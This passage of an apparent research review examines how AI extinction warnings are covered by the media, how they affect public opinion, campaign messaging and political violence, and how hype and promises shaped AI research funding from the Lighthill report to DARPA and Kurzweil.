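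Daily article counts could help separate the effect of open letters from that of product launches. Researchers could compare the share of AI coverage about extinction in the weeks after each letter with the share after major launches that came without one. If the share rises only after letters, the letters probably caused the change of subject, even if the products account for most of the total volume.

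### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this in the next decade above 10%. Within days, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X alone.

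The reactions then became news. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing to build a "death machine". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, though he thought the chance of things going wrong was lower. A Fox News columnist, whose column Formosa Deportiva published in Spanish as *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, doubted that most journalists had become pessimists but thought that the volume of coverage had fed a sense of impending crisis.

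Others had made Coxon's claim before. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball cites Bostrom's book, Hawking's warnings and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Axios reports that Amodei and many others had been giving its journalists similar warnings for years. If the content had hardly changed, it cannot explain the difference in coverage, which Axios attributes to "the tone and timing".

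Tone could plausibly explain the wave of coverage. Coxon gave a near deadline, accused his own employers and claimed to report what his colleagues believed. But he also resigned, which gave reporters a dated event and someone to interview. The coverage also followed real security incidents involving AI agents. These had been public for weeks, so they can't explain its exact timing, but they may explain why so many people listened. Ball suggests that Coxon's posts may have been a final straw amid wider unease about AI. Any of these factors could have been necessary, and a single episode can't show which were.

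Earlier departures could be used to test whether alarming rhetoric drives coverage. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* begins by noting that "another" AI researcher has quit. A researcher could collect the public statements of everyone who has left a laboratory over safety and rate each for its deadline, imagery and certainty. The analysis would also have to record each person's seniority and how recently there had been a security incident. If vivid statements got more coverage than calm ones made by equally senior people equally long after an incident, tone would explain part of the difference. Coxon's case already suggests that a person doesn't have to be senior to get coverage.

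Several critics thought reporters were too credulous. Ball complains that they hardly questioned why Coxon and Hubinger should be believed, and assumed that the people who make a technology must understand it best. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he went further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, criticizes the *New York Times* for presenting Coxon to listeners as a rebel whose action would "change everything", and writes that Coxon had been at Anthropic only a short time.

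Bode has a point about evidence, because Coxon's widely quoted posts report what people believe but give little reason to think those beliefs are right. But Bode also says Coxon claimed that software has become sentient, while the posts Ball quotes are about self-improving superintelligence, and a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. Hubinger and, in part, Amodei also gave some support to Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs.

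Not all the commentary was alarmed. An editorial in the Indian Express, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, joked that AI would have to "get in line" behind nuclear weapons and melting glaciers. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained in the Irish Times that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Sceptics therefore got some space, but someone would have to count news reports and broadcasts as well to find out whether they got much.

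### The charge of technopanic

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that the coverage from 2023 and early 2024 was a "technopanic", which they define as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium. That definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so it also covers justified alarm. Because they accept that algorithms can pose real threats, their case depends on showing that the coverage was out of proportion.

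They list some signs of the panic, including quasi-religious language about godlike machines, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping regulation and silence about the costs of those demands. The first two are elements of tone, but regulation is a policy that an author can propose calmly, so the list would count some calm writers as part of the panic.

Their explanation of why editors publish such material is more convincing. Newsrooms have lost advertising revenue and staff, and once one outlet has a dramatic story, others try to outdo it. Steve Rose, the *Guardian* editor who collected the five accounts of doom, reported that worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as best-case ones. He was comparing only two features, which had different contents and headlines, but a figure like that gives editors an incentive to commission more worst-case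 stories.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are downplayed. The 27-country count doesn't support this, since existential risk appeared in only 7.2% of the articles that reported negative effects. Those articles could draw more readers than others, but if each attracted five times as many as any other article about AI's harms, existential risk would still account for only about 28% of the readings (0.072 × 5 ÷ (0.072 × 5 + 0.928)). Magazine covers and front pages would raise the figure further, and it was probably higher in mid-2023 than on average. Existential risk may well get several times more attention than the article count suggests, but the claim that it gets most of the attention needs better evidence.

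Editors can answer the charge by saying that they were reporting what insiders said. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* in 2023 that many people in AI were privately worried, and Axios points out that lab staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them. If an industry's leaders say their product might kill everyone, that is news whether or not they are right.

This reply is a good defense of the *New York Times* headline about the extinction statement, which attributed the warning to industry leaders and put "Risk of Extinction" in quotation marks, but a poor defense of *Time*'s cover, which didn't attribute "THE END OF HUMANITY" to anyone. It also doesn't answer the complaint that reporters failed to check what they were told. Nielsen makes that complaint about AI coverage in general, which he thinks often follows industry sources and takes their claims at face value. Reporters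 with this habit would repeat the industry's promises as easily as its warnings, so cutting only the warnings would make the coverage more cheerful but no better checked.

Critics disagree about what the checking should involve. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* calls for journalists to explain how the rationalist and effective altruist communities influence discussions of AI risk. That would help readers judge whether several warnings are independent or come from people who share the same sources, but not whether the warnings are true. To check that, a reporter interviewing someone like Coxon could ask what he had seen inside the company that outsiders had not, and then ask colleagues who disagreed with him whether they had seen it too.

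## What warnings of extinction do to public opinion

Critics of extinction warnings often fear that people who worry about a future catastrophe will care less about the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial expressed this "distraction hypothesis" in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Other critics think the warnings frighten people without leading them to act, and some fear that the warnings will lead a few people to violence.

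### Two kinds of distraction

The distraction hypothesis combines a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions. A voter can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, separates the two claims and treats the institutional one as unresolved. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

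*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines, premise by premise, the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. One premise is that such talk leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI. The paper finds the hypothesis largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is good evidence that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but interest in AI as a whole was growing, so that attention might have grown even faster without talk of extinction.

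### Three experiments with headlines

The best test of the claim about individuals is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

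The experiments compared a control group, which read no headlines, with three groups that each read five news headlines and their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as an existential threat, another's described its present harms, and the third's described its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. The experiments can therefore show how reading about extinction affects people, but not whether an alarmed tone changes that effect.

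The first experiment took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked all three questions.

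The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
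| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of present harms. In the first experiment they raised one of those ratings, which is consistent with *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, but the evidence for that rise was weaker in the third experiment.

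The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, the perceived impact rose slightly. The uncorrected p-value of 0.45 for that rise implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the true change in that experiment was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. If the two experiments were about equally precise, their average is a fall of about 0.16, which chance could easily produce.

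Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterward, so the effect might fade within a day or build up over years of repetition. The control group had also lived through the 2023 coverage of extinction warnings, so comparing it with the other groups shows the effect of five more headlines, but not what people would think if nobody had ever warned them.

Ratings also let people avoid choosing between dangers, because someone can give every danger nine out of ten. A stricter test would have participants divide a hundred hours of parliamentary time between AI's present harms and its future risks. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants rank risks, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Hoes describes the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

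### An evening at Harvard

A live talk might change opinions more than headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models might capture human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they are trained on human data. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that the audience took before and after the event.

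Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers in order of size, so it can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. Between the two surveys, 54 people kept the same answer, 29 moved to a higher one and 6 moved to a lower one.

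The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with everyone's death in its title. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They may be unusually open to Soares's argument, which would make the talk look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. But they may also have had less room to raise their estimates than people who start near zero. The survey therefore can't show how the same talk would affect a random group of citizens.

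The event probably caused the change, since little else happened to the audience during that hour. But without a control group, it's unclear whether people responded to the arguments, to the mood of the room or, even though the survey was anonymous, to a sense of what the speaker hoped to see. About half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys, and anyone who left early in irritation is missing from the results.

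The size of the change depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Arguments may be most persuasive the first time people hear them. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people shaken by the talk may have decided they had known little before. The figure for experts is based on two people.

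*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, also found little change in specialists' views. AI experts became slightly more concerned after short readings on safety, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. Specialists may be harder to persuade because they have already heard the arguments, or a short reading may be too little to persuade anyone.

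### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners usually want people to act on a message as well as believe it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

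Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also varied their tactics, such as stressing a risk or appealing to consensus, and found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, which is modest evidence that the subject of a warning matters more than how the author presents it.

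Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's average. The mental health theme averaged well below zero because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

The method also compares messages only with one another. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade an extra 12 people in a hundred to sign a petition, and a message about extinction an extra 8. The extinction message would rank lower even though it worked. The themes that ranked highest might not work in practice, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

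Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, all of which are campaigning bodies. Their paper advises campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise, then use the resulting pressure to secure safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The researchers take extinction seriously and have no obvious reason to belittle the risk, but their message test supports a strategy that some of their employers could carry out.

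A British trial had a similar result for extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a preregistered, randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. In March 2026 the trial measured 3,467 adults' willingness to act after they had read about different harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Job losses did less well than in the American test, so the order of the themes other than extinction may depend on the country or the method.

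The post also notes that about 300 people marched through London in the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. Marching takes far longer than signing a petition, so the comparison shows little about which cause people care about more.

### Why belief, worry and action can differ

Belief is how probable someone thinks an event is, and worry is how much it occupies their mind. To act, a person also needs something to do that might make a difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may do nothing because no petition seems likely to stop a worldwide race to build AGI. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence may go to a council meeting about a data centre because the council can refuse permission that evening.

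According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental damage did most to make people willing to act. The group's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who campaign about it.

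Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on AI warnings. Research on climate change gives the general idea some support. Researchers writing in Scientific American found that messages of doom had no effect on people's climate beliefs or support for policies, and reduced their effort on a tree-planting task.

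Warnings of extinction may work better at the end of a message than at the beginning. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on American conservatives and liberals in focus groups where participants recorded their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophes. Focus groups are usually too small to measure how much the order matters, but the advice fits the other findings. Current problems give people a reason to care, and the break-in makes future catastrophes easier to imagine.

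Politicians may respond differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, another campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophe. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* adds that the group led efforts behind two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. A member of parliament can propose a law the week after hearing a warning, so having nothing useful to do is much less of a problem for politicians.

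### What the polls show

Polls from 2025 found plenty of concern about AI, much of it unrelated to extinction. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 American workers, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 32% expected AI to reduce their own job opportunities in the long run, 36% felt hopeful about its use at work, and 33% felt overwhelmed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 71% of Americans concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. *America's AI Angst*, an analysis by Young and Mendez for the polling company Ipsos, describes Americans as more nervous than excited about AI and attributes this largely to fear of the long term, which can include fear of unemployment as well as extinction.

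By 2026, large majorities supported controls on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that in February, more than eight in ten likely American voters backed human oversight. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% wanted Congress to make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI.

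Both organisations are active in the debate over AI safety, and the way they worded their questions may have helped to produce such large majorities. The first question came from the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The off-switch question asked voters whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to attract agreement, and an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. In the AI Policy Institute's own results, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it.

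In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, but far fewer people mention AI when the pollster doesn't. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov included AI in a list of options in 2023, about 17% chose it. Some people may not think of AI as a threat to humanity until someone suggests it, while others may think of it but feel silly saying so.

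Reluctance to use AI need not come from fear of extinction. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June poll in which 42% of 2,055 British adults said they deliberately limited their use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

Sources disagree about whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for a drop from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's research among the polls in which such concern held steady at around 60%. Differences in question wording could explain the conflict, and until someone checks, neither figure is good evidence that warnings have backfired.

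### How much could rhetoric explain?

The most useful series of surveys comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of existential risks. It has repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counted how many name AI.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
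| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest survey, 2026 | 34% |

The survey respondents came from Prolific and may follow technology more closely than most people. With about 300 people in each survey, the rise from 24% to 34% is probably real, but the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 17 percentage points.

Awareness rose by only 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024, well within sampling error, even though that year included the extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google. This suggests that warnings alone don't drive awareness. The larger increases came later, as AI became more capable and AI agents began to cause serious security incidents. The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026, along with the media attention they received.

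Internet searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but remained very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered a 16-year-old's suicide and its alleged connection with a chatbot. Search data are volatile, and people can support regulation without searching for it. Still, news coverage of the suicide seems to have aroused more interest in regulation than the most famous warning of extinction did.

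Rhetoric may still affect public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi found that even five headlines could change people's ratings, and millions of people have read many more than five. Earlier warnings may also have shaped how people understood later events. Without them, a reader in July 2026 might have seen the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary computer crime. If so, the warnings and the incident together caused the rise in concern, and their effects can't be neatly separated.

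Promises about AI probably affect public opinion too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental impact. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. A poll taken after years of warnings and promises shows only the combined effect of the warnings, the promises and everything else that happened.

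Book launches offer a way to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of AI incidents. A publisher sets the release date of a book like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* months ahead, so the date is unlikely to depend on that week's incidents. Researchers could survey the same large group of people shortly before and after publication, and ask which of them had read or heard about the book. They would have to repeat this for several books, because an incident could still occur in the same week by chance.

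### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect also tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Before the attack, he had allegedly told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race" and written a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams's opinion article presents his belief about extinction as the motive, but this is an allegation, not a court finding.

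Abrams argues that people who expect the end of the world will accept greater risks and more extreme actions to prevent it, because ordinary moral rules seem less binding. The article describes the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. Another example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who sent bombs for nearly twenty years in the hope of destroying industrial society.

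The argument is plausible, but these cases are weak evidence for it. Abrams chose them because violence occurred, so they can't show how often people with the same beliefs do nothing violent. Kaczynski began his campaign decades before the recent warnings about AI, so people can reach violent conclusions about technology without them. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so apocalyptic belief is a very poor predictor of violence.

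The belief that AI will kill everyone could cause violence even if it is a poor predictor of violence. If a warning convinced ten million people of this, and the belief led one in ten million of them to attempt an attack, the warning would cause one attack on average, and no opinion survey could detect the effect. The attacker might also have had other grievances or a mental illness, and might have found another target if the warning had never appeared. To estimate how much the warning contributed, researchers would need to compare attackers with non-violent people who held the same beliefs and had similar histories.

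Even if the warnings do contribute to violence, a calmer tone may not help. Abrams recommends facts over fear and quotes Dario Amodei's call for discussion that is "sober, fact-based", but also counts as an apocalyptic narrative a call by Amodei's company, Anthropic, to slow AI development. Someone who considers violence because he believes AI will kill his family could get that belief from a calm statement as easily as from an alarming one. If the content moves him rather than the tone, calmer wording would not reduce the danger of violence, and authors who believe the risk from AI is real could remove that danger only by keeping quiet. They can still state plainly that violence is wrong and would not stop other companies or countries from building the technology, and they can suggest lawful things for frightened readers to do.

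## Research funding and the fear of another AI winter

AI researchers have feared losing their funding for longer than they have feared that AI will cause human extinction. They call a period of falling funding and interest an AI winter, and usually blame it on expectations that the field failed to meet. Anyone who accepts that explanation has reason to be wary of both urgent promises, which can raise expectations too high, and urgent warnings, which might frighten funders away.

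### How a promise becomes a debt

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the people who hear them, whether or not they come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) examine how people use ideas about the future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty in the present. They cite the sociologist Harro van Lente, who compares a technological promise to a tacit contract. A team announces what its technology will do, investors or officials supply money before there is anything to sell, and the team then has to show progress. If it can't, the funders may withdraw, and the loss of credibility can spread to a whole profession or industry.

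*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a dissertation that draws on interviews with twelve researchers, describes a cycle of hype and disappointment. The cycle ends with a slow recovery as the technology improves and people adopt it.

Researchers may keep exaggerating even if they fear the funding cuts that could follow. In a hypothetical field of a hundred laboratories, one that exaggerates might gain $1 million in grants but add $3 million to the field's later cuts. Its own share of those cuts would be only $30,000, so it would still come out ahead. If all hundred exaggerated, the cuts would total $300 million, and each laboratory would gain $1 million but lose $3 million.

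Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that AI funders have plenty of money but expect quick results, and that this rewards researchers for overstating how fast and original their work is and for playing down its safety problems.

The cycle is not inevitable. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) has been cited for the objection that the cycle is too deterministic. Work citing it also mentions case studies in which one group's disappointment didn't lead others to withdraw their support. A historian who blames a particular cut on broken promises therefore needs more evidence than a promise followed by a cut. Ideally, the historian can show that the funder gave the broken promise as its reason and that similar research that had promised less kept its funding.

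### The Lighthill report

*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, says that AI's founders invented the name "artificial intelligence" to win funding for a summer workshop. Technology's Stories calls the field's American pioneers "consummate promise makers".

The usual example of the disappointment that followed is a survey of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill submitted in 1972 to the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill presented it as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought that work on factory automation had produced real gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was far more dismissive of "pure" research into AI itself. Lighthill,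 Sutherland and colleagues published the survey in 1973 as *Lighthill Report*, with comments from four other scientists. According to Work, the report led to severe cuts in funding for university research.

The sequence of events fits the theory, but the motive is less clear. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report appeared to be independent. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He might therefore have criticised pure AI research even if its leaders had promised very little.

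Lighthill's tone probably mattered less than his commission. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, pointed out that the report was meant to help the Council decide on requests for money. He also noted that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. A report so poorly referenced would have had little effect if a stranger had sent it in. If Work is right that British and American government funding began to fall by the late 1960s, the report can't have started the decline.

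The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. In a set of slides, he reports that membership of SIGART, the AI group of a large computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, about 23% a year. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, summarises his view that the elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon felt a funding "frost" while the wider field grew. Membership measures interest in AI rather than funding, though, and the growth of an American organisation is compatible with deep cuts in Britain. Haigh's figures are good evidence against a worldwide collapse of interest, but they don't show that Lighthill's report did no harm.

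### DARPA's two ways of asking for money

Haigh dates the real AI winter to the end of the 1980s. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, he describes a government-funded bubble that burst and left AI in a slump for two decades. The bubble formed around expert systems, programs that apply logical rules to stored facts to give advice, for example on medical treatment. Work cites a textbook's claim that nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group at the time.

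Some of the government money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, through a programme called Strategic Computing. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold it to Congress. His colleague Robert Kahn's vision for the programme seemed impossible to sell in Washington, so Cooper helped to build the pitch around three military systems, including a self-driving vehicle. These gave politicians a clear idea of what they were paying for. They also made van Lente's tacit contract explicit, because politicians could see whether a vehicle stayed on the road even if they couldn't judge progress in machine intelligence.

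By the 1990s, Work reports, companies associated AI with overhype and underachievement, and researchers had to stop calling their tools AI to make them acceptable. This fits the theory better than the British case does, because the name itself had become a liability. But neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, were attracting new money as faith in expert systems declined.

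In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, an official at DARPA, asked a group of advisers to define an initiative in neural networks. About 2,000 people had just attended a conference on the subject in San Diego. The group recommended a call for position papers, which brought in almost 300. Before they arrived, one adviser suggested a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) contains the results. The study's panels heard about 250 presentations and surveyed 77 applications. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the participants three questions that they repeated throughout: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques could do the same job.

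The study's director, Bernard Widrow, wrote that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over solid work and made it difficult for DARPA to get involved. He wrote that the field would have to prove itself by solving important problems in a way that nothing else could. According to Work, who follows an earlier history by Guice, DARPA deliberately presented the report as a dispassionate account that gave objective reasons for military funding.

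The report shows enthusiasm for neural networks in places. In the foreword, Lupo predicts that they will be the next major advance in computing, and many of the panel members were leading advocates of the technology. *Military Funding*, a page on a Swarthmore College website, attributes to him the even bolder remark that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI". Neural networks could thus benefit from AI's bad reputation.

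DARPA then spent money, though less than the study had suggested. The study proposed more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988 DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, after which it would decide whether to continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That is about $23 million a year, a little under half the proposed rate. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* says the new programme grew out of the study, so the link between a text and a grant is documented in this case.

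It is harder to show that the calm tone helped. Lupo wanted an initiative before the study began, and the excitement that Widrow complained about had helped to attract DARPA's attention. The survey of 77 applications might have persuaded officials whatever its tone. Lighthill's funder also had leanings before it saw his report, so both reports may have justified decisions more than they changed minds.

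People still remember the crash. Brown and Michael study how people use old, failed forecasts to manage new ones, and Work found researchers doing this in 2016. One older academic who had lived through an earlier rise and crash wondered what might "soften the landing" this time. Garvey (2018) complains that discussions of AI hype neglect the field's early mistakes, which makes people more likely to repeat them. Memories of a crash can make researchers cautious even if parts of them, such as the idea of a worldwide winter in the 1970s, are wrong.

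### Kurzweil in Congress and at NASA

Kurzweil did not write calmly, so if his promises brought in money, a calm tone can't be necessary to attract funding. According to the abstract of Geraci's 2010 book, the vision of uploaded minds and supremely intelligent machines "promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI". Geraci supports this with several examples in his article of the same year.

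The most striking example is the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law in December 2003. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for the bill, and he told legislators that human beings were "not staying with the limitations of biology". Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. But he names no legislator who changed a vote because of it, and witnesses who speak for a bill are usually invited by people who already support it. Kurzweil considered nanotechnology essential to his forecast, but it also had many other uses.

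Geraci has better evidence of influence on officials. In 2001, two years before the act, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on technologies for improving human performance. Its organisers were Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, who directed a programme on intelligent systems. They argued that such improvement should be a national priority. Bainbridge later helped found a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. A programme director who believes in uploading may well favour research that leads towards it, although Geraci identifies no grant that Bainbridge or Roco approved for that reason.

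Urgent writing does seem to have affected the act's wording. Geraci reports that worries about human cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines came up in the debate and went into the final text. This doesn't show whether such writing affected the size of the budget, and its influence on the wording came from fear as much as from hope.

*Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner than You Think*, a 2007 report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, refers to Kurzweil, discusses the Singularity and calls nanotechnology's likely effects on society hard to overestimate. The report shows that Kurzweil's ideas were present in Washington, but it doesn't show that they affected any budget. Geraci's British example is even weaker evidence of an effect on funding. A document for the government's Office of Science and Technology discussed intelligent machines seriously but described them as unlikely,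 and some scientists dismissed it as uninformed.

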